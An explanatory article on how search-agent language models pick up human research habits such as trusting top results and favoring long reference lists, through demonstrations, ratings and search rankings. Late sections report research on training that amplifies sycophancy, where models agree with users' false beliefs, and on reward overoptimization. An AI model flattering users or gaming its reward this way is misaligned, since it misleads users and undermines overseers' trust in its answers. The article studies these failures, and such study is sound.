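# What language models inherit from human demonstrations of web research habits

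## How language models learn to research the web from people

A language model is a program trained to continue a text, one word or piece of a word at a time. A search agent is a language model that issues search queries, chooses results to open and answers from what it finds. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek can all work as search agents. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users and found that the share of replies involving a web search rose over time on all four platforms.

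Some language models learned part of how to research the web from people. Developers recorded people searching the web and answering questions, trained models to copy the recordings, and then trained them further on people's ratings of answers. The first prominent system of this kind was OpenAI's WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a version of GPT-3 trained to use a text-only browser. Such recordings capture people's habits along with their skill, without marking which is which. These habits include trusting top results, relying on familiar source names and favoring many citations. Some of them may be sensible, since search engines usually rank a page first for a reason. Where a model's habit came from and whether it leads to true answers are separate questions that need separate evidence.

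### Five choices in one search

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) ask models who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. They invented the symposium and a collection of twenty short documents so that a model could not rely on its memory. Three of the documents support the correct answer, Ines Ashdown, two support a wrong one, Maren Morrow, and the other fifteen are irrelevant.

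In one logged run, the agent, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, searched for "Stellenbrook Symposium 2003 director" and received three results. The first was the symposium's bulletin, with a snippet that broke off after the name Maren. The second was "Recollections of the Stellenbrook Symposium", with a snippet that broke off after Ines. The third was a page about an unrelated Maren Marek. The agent opened the bulletin and then the recollections, and answered that the two sources disagreed, without saying which was more likely to be right.

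Habits can first enter web research through the query, since its wording affects which pages come up. Amani and colleagues note that people's queries are typically two to four words long. The agents they studied wrote longer queries, though still far shorter than the users' prompts, so models do not simply copy how people write queries.

Haiku then opened the results in the order they were listed. This might reflect trust in the top result or the official sound of the word "bulletin", and one run isn't enough to tell which. Xiao and Yu could begin to separate the two explanations because they ran the same question again with the positions of the two conflicting documents swapped.

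The Stellenbrook answer has no citations, so it can't illustrate the next two choices, which passage to quote and which claim to attach it to. Nakano and colleagues print their model's answer to a real question about why people decided that certain words were "bad". The model had collected five passages from Vermont Public Radio, the University of Virginia's news service and the language-teaching company Babbel. Every citation in the answer's text points to the Vermont Public Radio page. The other two sites appear only in the reference list, where they make the answer look more widely sourced than it is. A person who answered the same question in the same browser quoted the Association for Psychological Science once and Dictionary.com twice, and cited all three passages. A preference for well-known outlets or long reference lists would show up in choices like these, but two answers are too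 few to establish one.

The last choice is when to stop. Haiku stopped after one search and two openings because the experiment allowed three actions. With more actions, it could have searched again and found two more documents for Ashdown and one for Morrow. Outside an experiment, training can influence when a model stops searching. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) used stronger models to produce example searches and, where several runs on a task succeeded, kept only the shortest correct ones, so a model trained on them sees very little double-checking.

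### How the training works

During pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It picks up language, facts and much of what people tend to say about them, but it does not learn to operate a browser. Nakano and colleagues explain that GPT-3 could not have used their browser because it did not know the format of the commands.

Researchers collected demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of a person's actions on a task, here searching, opening pages, quoting and answering. Each step pairs what was on the person's screen with what they did next. Behavior cloning trains a model to predict the action that the demonstrator took in the same situation. It is one form of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples of a desired output. The training gives credit only for matching the demonstrator's action, so if a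 demonstrator clicked a link because it came first, predicting that click gets as much credit as predicting one that the demonstrator had thought about.

Ratings enter through comparisons. A comparison is a person's judgment of which of two answers to the same question is better. Developers can train a separate model, the reward model, on many comparisons, so that it scores new answers as human raters would. They then have two ways to use the scores:

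- In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task, receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The score need not come from a reward model. The developers of *QUEST* (2026), a recent research agent, used rubrics and fact-checking.
- In best-of-n sampling, the model produces n answers and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This involves no further training of the answering model, so whatever taste the raters had acts only on the selection.

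Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without using a reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

How an agent's answers are scored in training affects which human habits it keeps. A reward model trained on human ratings applies the raters' tastes to every answer it scores. Checking answers against known facts leaves those tastes out and should reduce habits that lead to wrong answers, though habits that don't affect the score could remain.

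Human demonstrations play a smaller part than they once did. Amani and colleagues describe a shift from early systems that learned browsing by imitation to recent ones trained end to end with reinforcement learning. One reason, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), is that imitation and DPO are poorly suited to research in which each step depends on what the last one found. Records of experts at work are also slow and expensive to collect, according to the survey *Deep Research* (2025), and many developers now have a stronger model generate the examples. Others write rules that generate them, as *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) notes. *QUEST* learned from examples generated by another research agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.2 polished some of the reports. A model trained this way could still pick up a human habit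 if the model that generated its examples had it.

Researchers still record people browsing. *WebChain* (2026) is a collection of 31,725 human sessions on real websites, made for training web agents. For *MolmoWeb* (2026), Snorkel AI managed the workers who browsed. The workers had instructions to wait for the page to load after each action, and the recording tool could warn them if they went too fast. Such recordings show how paid people browse under instructions, which may differ from how they browse at home.

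### Four routes from people to models

Human habits can reach a search agent through pretraining text, demonstrations, comparisons, and the rankings of the search engine it uses.

Pretraining text is full of people recommending things and vouching for sources. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) gave an open model that had only been through pretraining the words "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", and it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 tries. After "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10. The model already associated different browsers with recommendations and with fame before it was trained to answer questions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared the influence of pretraining with that of later training. They fine-tuned two open models on each other's instruction data, then measured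 32 cognitive biases, such as the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. The tests involved no web search, but a habit that appears in a model after behavior cloning may have been there before it.

A demonstration contains the steps of a search, so a model can learn from it how to choose what to open or when to stop. Comparisons of finished answers can teach a model to supply what raters like, such as long lists of references, even if no demonstrator ever did. The rater is now often another model, in which case the model being trained learns that model's preferences, wherever they came from.

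The search engine is the easiest route to overlook because it lies outside the model. Search engines learn from their users, so even an agent with no habits of its own would get results that people's habits had helped to rank. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the antitrust case against Google, as excerpted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, describes how Google collects data on which links users click, how long they hover over them, and how quickly they come back. Google trains Navboost, one of its ranking systems, on 13 months of this data. If people click the top result out of habit, their clicks can help keep it on top unless the engine corrects for this.

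Search engines also differ in the sites they return. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results given to ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from those given to Claude. With such different results, two agents with identical preferences would cite different sites. The way people write can also affect retrieval. News writers put the main facts first, and many retrieval systems favor documents whose relevant passage comes early. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models as retrievers on documents with the relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end. The retrievers came to favor whichever position their training data had favored.

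A finished system's behavior is hard to trace to a single source. Nakano and colleagues asked their model 64 times what a wedding looks like. Twenty answers contained the word "America" or "American", and only four centered on some other named culture. They list the pretraining data, internet search data, the contractors and their own research team as possible influences. The demonstrations also mix influences, because demonstrators work from a search engine's results, so a recorded click on the top link reflects both the person's choice and the engine's ranking.

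### What a claim of inheritance needs

An inherited habit is a human habit that is present in the training data and that the model has because of that data. To show that a model has one takes four things:

1. People have the habit.
2. The habit is present in the data from which the model learned.
3. The model shows the habit.
4. Changing the data changes the model.

A resemblance between what people do and what models do meets only the first and third conditions. It is the easiest evidence to gather, but it can mislead. For example, people remember the first items of a list better than those in the middle. Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, trained a small neural network to detect whether a number had appeared in a list of random integers, and the network was also most accurate on the items at the start. It was not trained on any human writing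 or human choices, so the cause must lie in the network's design or in the task.

Models' trust in top results could also come partly from their architecture rather than from people. Most language models are transformers with a causal mask, which lets each word draw only on the words before it. Experiments in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) indicate that the mask alone biases a model toward the beginning of a sequence, and that training data then shapes this bias further. Instructions are another possible explanation for search habits. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for a different OpenAI model, it searched on 478 of 1,000 prompts, down from 634, with no change to its training.

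The second condition is hard to check. Parikh followed three open models through their training and found that DPO moved their brand recommendations by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet a search for advice requests among 260,000 preference pairs for one family of these models found only three pairs in which the preferred answer named the brand that models came to favor. Other models had selected the preferred answers, and Parikh suspects that the brand preference came from them. So a developer who finds almost no examples of a habit in the data can't rule out the data as its source.

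Much therefore depends on the fourth condition, which Song, Park and colleagues (2026) met in *Source Preference in the Wild* by using invented shops. They trained three models by DPO to choose the better of two products, and varied how often the better one carried a particular shop name. When it carried the name in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70 to 75% of the time between equally good products. At 20% they chose it 25 to 29% of the time, and at 50% they showed no preference. The training data clearly caused the behavior, so a model can learn a source preference from data. But because people have no habits involving invented shops, the experiment doesn't show whether models have learned any particular human preference this way.

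Some routes are easier to test this way than others. Fine-tuning data is fairly easy to alter. Itzhak and colleagues consider pretraining a model again on different text costly and unrealistic, so claims about that route will usually rest on indirect evidence. A search engine's ranking is easy to rearrange, but if the agent's answers change as a result, the habit may come from the ranking alone. The model has inherited the habit only if it learned it in training and keeps it when the ranking no longer reflects what people click.

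## How people search, judge and cite web pages

A model can inherit only the habits that people have. Researchers have watched people search the web since the early 2000s, usually with students as participants. Several experiments changed what participants saw to find out why they clicked.

### Position in the results

A position effect is a change in what people choose or believe caused only by an item's place in a list. People may also click the top result because the search engine has ranked a more relevant page first, so researchers reorder the results and check whether clicks follow the page or stay at the same position.

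In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked what Cornell University undergraduates looked at as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where New York's tallest mountain is. The first 34 students saw Google's normal results. Another 22 saw the results in their normal order, with the top two swapped, or in reverse. None of them suspected tampering. Five other people then ranked the results by how promising they looked.

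The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first much more. In about four out of ten clicks on the first result, the eye tracker recorded no look at the second before the click.

The clearest evidence that position influenced students' choices comes from cases where a student clicked only one of the top two results and the judges thought one of them was better. In Google's normal order, students chose the better result 19 times out of 20 when it came first, but only 2 times out of 7 when it came second. With the top two swapped, the figures were 15 out of 16 and 7 out of 17. Students who went by relevance alone would have picked the better result about as often in either position. Joachims, Granka and colleagues calculated in a longer account of the experiment, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*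 (2007), that gaps this large would arise about three times in a thousand if position made no difference. However, that calculation treats the clicks as independent, and they came from a small group of students.

Students did react to bad rankings. Reversing the list moved the average click from position 2.66 to 4.03, but judges still rated the clicked results as less relevant than those students clicked in the normal order. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) adds that students with worse rankings looked more carefully and still succeeded less often. This is not independent confirmation, because the paper uses the same design as the Cornell study and five of its six authors worked on both.

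Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, tested whether a result's position affects clicks. They gave 30 science students in Dublin 16 computing questions and a simulated Google that listed results in normal or reverse order. Google's top result drew 70% of first clicks in its usual place and 10% at the bottom of the page. The tenth result's share rose from 2% to 41% when it moved to the top. Another 14 students, who ranked the results without knowing Google's order, largely agreed with Google about which were best, so the students who clicked the tenth result had better options on the same page. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that people searched longer and succeeded less often when the right result was low on the page.

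In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the Cornell design in 2016 with 25 students in Germany and found that position had a weaker effect on clicks. Position had more influence than relevance on what the students looked at, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. Even at the bottom of a reversed list, Google's top result drew about half of the clicks. Most of the students were taking library and information science or related subjects, and may have had lessons in searching. They also rated the results themselves after each task. The researchers consider this an improvement on outside judges, but students could have rated a result as relevant because they had already chosen it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people in general now rely less on position when choosing what to click.

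Researchers disagree about why people favor the top results. Joachims and colleagues suspect that people trust the search engine. Hargittai, Fullerton and colleagues (2010), who watched more than a hundred college students search, also concluded that many trust whatever the engine ranks highly. Keane and colleagues lean toward satisficing, or taking the first good enough option instead of looking for the best. People who trust the engine would click the top result even if it looked poor, while people who satisfice would move down until something looked adequate. A recorded click on a good top result fits both explanations, so a developer couldn't use it to tell which habit a model was copying.

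### Signs of a reliable site

People also have to decide whether to believe the pages they open. A credibility cue is a surface feature that they take as a sign of reliability, such as a known name, a domain ending or a list of references.

In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (2002), Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues asked 2,684 people, recruited through charities, to visit two live websites on the same subject, choose the more credible one and comment on each. The study covered 100 sites in ten categories. Of the 2,440 comments, 46.1% mentioned the look of the site, such as its layout, fonts or colors, while 14.3% mentioned the accuracy of the information, 14.1% the site's name or reputation, and 8.8% who ran it. In a parallel study, 15 health and finance experts cared less about appearance and more about the quality of the information.

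People don't always report what sways them. In an earlier poll of 1,500 US internet users, people called features such as a privacy policy vital to a site's credibility, yet fewer than 1% of the comments that Fogg and colleagues collected mentioned one. Comments can also leave out what mattered, since someone who wrote only about a site's colors could have been swayed by its familiar name. The sites also differed in many ways, so the percentages show what people noticed, not how much each feature changed their minds.

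Some of these cues are unlikely to reach a model. WebGPT's demonstrators used a text-only browser, which showed them almost none of a page's layout, so they had little opportunity to judge pages by it. Names, domain endings and reference lists still appear in plain text.

Metzger, Flanagin and Medders (2010), in *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online*, identified six mental shortcuts that people use to judge what they read online. Metzger and Flanagin (2015) explain them in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*. Four could shape which pages people choose and when they stop looking:

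- Reputation: people find a source more credible if they recognize its name.
- Endorsement: people believe a source that others believe, whether those others are friends or a large number of strangers.
- Consistency: people accept a claim once another independent source agrees with it, and stop checking.
- Self-confirmation: people believe information that fits what they already think and discount information that doesn't, however well sourced it is.

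The other two mostly lead people to distrust a site, for instance because it has spelling mistakes or unexpected advertising.

Metzger and Flanagin note that shortcuts can work as well as methods that take more effort. In a survey they report, 3,991 US adults said they used both, and often mentioned checking other websites. But in other research they review, internet users say they only rarely or occasionally verify what they find.

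Two of the shortcuts would be hard to recognize in a recording. A person relying on consistency may stop after finding two pages that agree, even if one copied the other. A person who already believes an answer may accept the first page that supports it, which would look much like finding good evidence quickly.

### How fact-checkers read

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) compared ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students. Participants thought aloud as they worked with live websites and could leave a site whenever they liked.

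In the first task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles on bullying from two medical groups with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advised schools against anti-bullying programs that focus on particular groups of students. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five of the historians wouldn't clearly choose, and 60% of the students chose the College.

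Seven of the ten historians commented on the references below the College's article, and most took them as a reason to trust it. Six of the ten references were peer-reviewed articles, but a writer can misuse a real source. Francis Collins, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, had accused the College of taking language from his book out of context. A reference list could similarly sway people who rate a model's answers.

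Wineburg and McGrew attribute the fact-checkers' success to lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about its source. The second task shows how it works. Participants saw an article on minimumwage.com arguing that higher wages would raise food prices and cost jobs. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which calls itself a nonprofit research organization. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, Berman and Company, created both. One fact-checker, Checker A, took a little over two minutes to size them up:

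1. She glanced at the article for six seconds and opened the site's "About" page, where she found the institute's name.
2. She opened the institute's own site in a new tab, read its description of itself and called it "profoundly not helpful".
3. She searched Google for the institute in another tab. After scanning the snippets, she skipped the first four results and opened an entry on the watchdog site SourceWatch, which described the institute as a public relations firm's front group.
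4. She followed the entry's citation to a National Public Radio story and searched the page for the institute's name. A New York Times reporter had gone to its address and seen no sign of an office.
5. Only then did she return to the original article, which she now judged to be advancing an agenda.

All ten fact-checkers traced the site to Berman or his firm, compared with six historians and 40% of the students. Leaving the page alone was not enough. One historian searched for "minimum wage.com", with a space in the name, and got a page of results from the organization she was trying to investigate.

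In the third task, participants had to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine students who sued California over teacher tenure. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. The student participants were the fastest this time.

| Average result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Judging the Academy's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
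| Investigating minimumwage.com, before a hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Finding who paid for the lawsuit (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Time to find Welch's name | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

Scores on the lawsuit task depended partly on method. Student 17 found Welch's name in 34 seconds on a site created by a teachers' union federation and accepted it without comment. He was right, but an answer from a single questionable source earned only one point. Checker D took 50 seconds and spent nearly 20 of them reading the results page before clicking, which Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint. She then skipped the first three results, all connected to Welch's own organization, and confirmed Wikipedia's account in the Washington Post.

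The first two tasks also suited fact-checkers, because both involved organizations that were not what they seemed. Knowing who is behind a site would matter less if the sponsor were obvious. The groups were small, and two of the historians worked much like the fact-checkers. Still, the gap on those two tasks is wide, and the participants' recorded steps make its cause clear.

### Clicks as training data for rankings

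Search engines such as Google learn from clicks, so people's habit of clicking the top result can keep a page there just because it was popular early. Keane and colleagues point out that rankings that count links could have the same problem, because people are more likely to link to pages they found at the top.

Click models try to separate a page's relevance from its position. Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025), in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, set out one of the most common, the position-based model:

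P(click) = P(relevant) × P(examined at this position)

Suppose all searchers look at the first result and half look at the third. If the first is relevant to 40% of searchers and the third to 60%, the first will get clicks from 40% but the third from only 30%. A ranking system trained on raw clicks would keep the two in the wrong order.

Unbiased learning to rank is the attempt to train on clicks without this error. A standard method, inverse propensity scoring, divides the weight of each click by the probability that people examined the clicked result's position. In the example, each click on the third result counts double, which raises that result's total to 60% and moves it ahead of the first.

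The method works only with an estimate of how often people examine each position. Search companies can get one by randomly swapping results for some users, but they are often reluctant to experiment on their customers. Petrov and colleagues at the travel company Viator instead had GPT-4o-mini score the results of 8,439 past searches for relevance, one at a time so that their order couldn't influence the scores. Then they compared clicks on results that had the same score but different positions. If people clicked such results 10% of the time in first position and 4% of the time in fifth, they would be 40% as likely to examine the fifth position as the first.

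A ranking system trained with these estimates matched Viator's existing one on a standard measure of quality and did about 2% better on a measure that gives more weight to bookings from lower positions. Both tests used past data, so they don't show how customers would respond to the new rankings.

The position-based model assumes that position affects only whether people look at a result, but the Cornell students looked at the top two results about equally and still favored the first. Petrov and colleagues' estimates would include some of that preference, because they come from clicks rather than eye movements.

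Joachims and colleagues proposed avoiding the problem another way, by learning only from clicks that go against the ranking. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, the search engine infers that the third looked more relevant, but it learns nothing from someone who always clicks the top result. These inferences agreed with human judges 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5%.

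All these methods address how a result's position affects clicks, but not people's other habits. If people click a page because they recognize its name, the engine still counts those clicks as evidence of relevance, and a search agent will find familiar names near the top.

### Whose searches to record

Average searchers and fact-checkers would give a developer very different demonstrations. In their first five minutes with the minimum-wage article, 80% of the Stanford students did not investigate who was behind the site. Many of their recordings would show someone scrolling, clicking around the same site and answering from it. The fact-checkers left after an average of 37 seconds and visited about six sites before reaching a conclusion. Through behavior cloning, a model would learn to stay on the site from the students' recordings and to leave it from the fact-checkers'.

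Hiring highly educated demonstrators wouldn't solve this, since most of the historians searched much as the students did. Keeping only demonstrations that end in a correct answer might not solve it either. Student 17's search would pass that filter, and a developer who kept the shortest correct runs would prefer it to Checker D's. Careless clicking can also look like good judgment when the search engine ranks results well. Joachims and colleagues calculated that a person who always clicked the first result would pick the better of the top two in 62.4% of cases.

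A log of fact-checkers' actions would omit their reasons. The 20 seconds that Checker D spent reading snippets would appear only as a pause before she opened a lower result. A model trained on the log could learn to skip the top results without learning when to do so, which might be no better than always clicking them. To teach a model her reasons, a developer would have to record them, as Wineburg and McGrew did by asking participants to think aloud.

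## Why imitation and ratings can pass on shortcuts

Neither behavior cloning nor training on comparisons checks whether an answer is true. The mathematics shows which shortcuts each method should pass on and what could prevent this, but not whether any particular model has learned one.

### Copying a mixed group

In behavior cloning, the model receives x, the text on the screen, and gives each possible action a, such as opening the first result, a probability π(a | x). Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study a widely used form of the training, which minimizes the log loss:

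Loss(π) = −average of log π(a | x) over all recorded steps

A step adds nothing to the loss if the model gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 1, and it adds more the lower that probability was. With enough data, the loss is lowest when the model takes each action as often as the demonstrators did on the same screen. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, write this as an average over k demonstrators who contribute equally:

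π(a | x) = [π₁(a | x) + … + πₖ(a | x)] / k

Suppose a results page lists a health blog first and a pharmacology institute third. An expert opens the third result because she knows the publisher, and a novice opens the first because it is first. Each made half of the recordings of this page, and nothing on the screen tells the model who is searching or which publisher deserves trust. If the model opens the first result with probability p and the third with probability 1 − p, its loss is

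−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = ½, where it is 0.69, so the model learns to choose randomly between the expert's behavior and the novice's, though neither person chose at random. A model that copied the expert 99% of the time would have a loss of 2.31, so training would make it copy her less often. If novices had made 80% of the recordings, the model would open the first result 80% of the time.

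Better demonstrators would not fully solve this. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) describes a driver who adjusts to the speed limit and a model that can't see the limit. The model learns the driver's average speed, which is too fast on some roads and too slow on others. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) makes the general point that copying even an optimal demonstrator can give poor results if she sees something the model can't.

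The model may recover some of what the expert knows. The institute's name is on the screen, so if experts open its pages in many recordings, the model can learn to favor the name. Without the expert's reasons for that preference, the model might open the institute's pages even on subjects the institute knows little about. Earlier steps can also reveal some of her expertise, for instance through the technical terms in her queries. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls what only the expert can see privileged information and uses the history of a task to infer part of it.

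However, the history becomes misleading once the model itself acts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of her choices, without being told where the prize was, picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the opened box always held it in the recordings, although the true chance is one half. A search agent could make the same mistake with the institute's page. If everyone who opened the third result had a good reason to trust it, a model that opened it by chance might quote it just as confidently.

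### Wrong reasons and compounding errors

A model can also predict a demonstrator's actions from the wrong feature of the screen. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded actions very well but is useless on the road, because the light stays off until the model brakes. Causal confusion is the error of treating something that accompanies the demonstrator's action as its cause.

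Testing the model on held-out recordings won't reveal the problem, because the light comes on in those too. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from a driving simulation in which one model was given the car's past positions and another was not. The model with the extra information predicted held-out recordings better but had almost twice as many collisions when it drove.

Suppose that demonstrators of web research usually stop once they have enough evidence, which usually takes three quotations. A model that sees how many quotations it has collected could learn to stop at three, regardless of their content. It could also learn that the expert likes addresses ending in ".org" when she was choosing publishers she knew. To find out which explanation is right, de Haan and colleagues would have the developer change the situation and ask the expert what she would do, or let the model act on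 each explanation and see which works. For example, the developer could give the same page a different domain ending and ask the expert whether she would still choose it.

Errors can also build up over a long search, because one wrong click takes the model to a page that no demonstrator visited, where it has no example to follow. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a model that departs from the expert's choice with probability ε on the screens the expert would reach. Over T steps, the model can make as many as T²ε extra mistakes. With a 1% error rate and a 20-step search, that is up to 4 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if no error led to another. The paper proposes a remedy called DAgger, which lets the model act, asks the expert what she would have done on the screens it reached, and adds her answers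 to the training data.

Foster and colleagues show that the worst case is less common than researchers had thought. If the expert always does the same thing on the same screen, and the model uses the same rule at every step, the gap between the model's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the total reward also has a fixed limit, the gap doesn't grow with length at all. But training on a group of demonstrators who disagree is like training on one inconsistent expert, and with inconsistent experts the gap can grow quadratically again. The proofs also assume that the model can represent how the expert chooses, which it can't if she relies on something off the screen.

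Compounding errors make it harder to trace an agent's habits to human demonstrations because they produce behavior that no demonstrator showed. An agent that wanders through irrelevant pages after one bad click may have learned from people who never did that.

### How a taste becomes a reward

Training on comparisons starts from a formula for how people choose. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a score r and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

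P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = σ(r_A − r_B)

The reward model learns its scores by minimizing −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) over the recorded comparisons, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A difference of 1 point means raters prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Suppose two answers are equally accurate but one has a longer list of references, and raters choose that one 60% of the time. The reward model should then score it higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If raters also choose accurate answers over inaccurate ones 60% of the time, and the effects of the two preferences on the score add up, an inaccurate answer with a long list will tie with an accurate answer without one. Collecting more comparisons would give a more precise estimate of this 0.41 bonus but wouldn't remove it. If answers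 with long lists tended to be more accurate, some of the bonus would be justified, but the reward model would add it either way.

Raters can also teach a reward model something they didn't intend. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports causal confusion in reward models for three robot tasks, even with many comparisons. If a rater prefers careful answers, and those answers happen to have more references, the reward model could learn to score answers by their number of references.

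Training then turns the scores into behavior. The usual objective seeks a high reward while keeping the model close to its starting point, π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues give the solution, where x is now the question and y an answer:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. If 10% of a model's answers have long reference lists and are otherwise as good as the rest, a bonus of 0.41 raises their share to 14% with β = 1. With β = 0.1, the same bonus raises it to about 86%, although raters preferred such answers only 60% of the time. Real training may stop well short of these shares.

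DPO aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, its loss is

−log σ( β log [π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)] − β log [π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)] )

Training lowers this loss by making w more likely relative to l, compared with the starting model. If raters preferred w for its references, the model becomes more likely to produce the features that set w apart, including such references. The raters' tastes therefore still influence the model, even without a reward model.

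Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, roughly, such training makes a behavior more common when it is overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. They tested this on agreement with a user's false belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several new answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment didn't involve references, but the theorem covers any behavior that can appear in an answer.

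The same theory shows how ratings could remove a habit, since a few cases in which raters firmly reject a cue can outweigh many in which they mildly like it. Suppose raters prefer the longer list of references 60% of the time in nine of ten kinds of comparison, but reject it 99% of the time in the tenth, where the references are plainly irrelevant. The longer list's average advantage, measured in log odds as in the Bradley–Terry model, is then slightly negative.

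### Choosing the best of 64

Best-of-n sampling shows how much selecting for high scores can also select for an irrelevant cue, such as a reassuring tone. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's quality and the cue. The two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The system keeps the highest-scoring of 64 answers, as the best version of WebGPT did.

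The highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the total score is √2, so the winner scores about 3.3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for dividing this up:

Expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(cue)]

With equal variances, quality and reassuring tone each account for half of the winning answer's gain in score, or about 1.7 standard deviations. A typical winner therefore has a more reassuring tone than about 95% of the model's ordinary answers. If the score had measured quality alone, the winner would have gained 2.3 standard deviations in quality.

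Even if the cue's variance were only a quarter of quality's, the winner would be about one standard deviation above average on the cue. It would also gain 2.1 standard deviations in quality, close to the maximum, so a developer who looked only at quality would have little reason to suspect that selection had also favored the cue.

Quality always improves in this example, so the selection is useful even though it spreads the cue. Selection with real reward models can do worse. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model to stand in for human raters and trained smaller ones on its judgments. As they selected more strongly for high scores from the smaller models, the large model's score first rose and then fell. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) offers a possible reason. Pushing a measure up does little harm when the gap between the measure and the goal follows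 a normal distribution, but if extreme gaps are more common, the two can start to move in opposite directions. The length of a reference list could behave like this, since nothing limits how long it can get.

Gao and colleagues also found that more comparisons generally reduced the problem. This would help with a smaller model's random errors but not with a preference the raters share. In their experiment the large model's judgments were correct by definition, so if it gave higher scores to answers with long reference lists, a smaller model that learned to do the same would count as more accurate.

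### Falsehoods that training rewards

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) helps sort these failures by cause. GPT-3 wrongly answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, because it had not learned multiplication well enough. The largest version of GPT-3 answered "seven years of bad luck" when asked what happens if you smash a mirror. People often write that, so repeating it is a good prediction of human text. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood. Nakano and colleagues define the term more broadly, as a false statement that the training objective encourages even with unlimited data and computing power. Non-imitative falsehoods, which include most invented facts, occur when a model fails at the objective.

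Larger models predict text better, so they should make fewer multiplication mistakes but repeat more common misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. On 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, the largest models of the time were generally the least truthful. This alone doesn't prove imitation, since the questions' wording could also have caused larger models to make more mistakes. Lin and colleagues tested that possibility separately.

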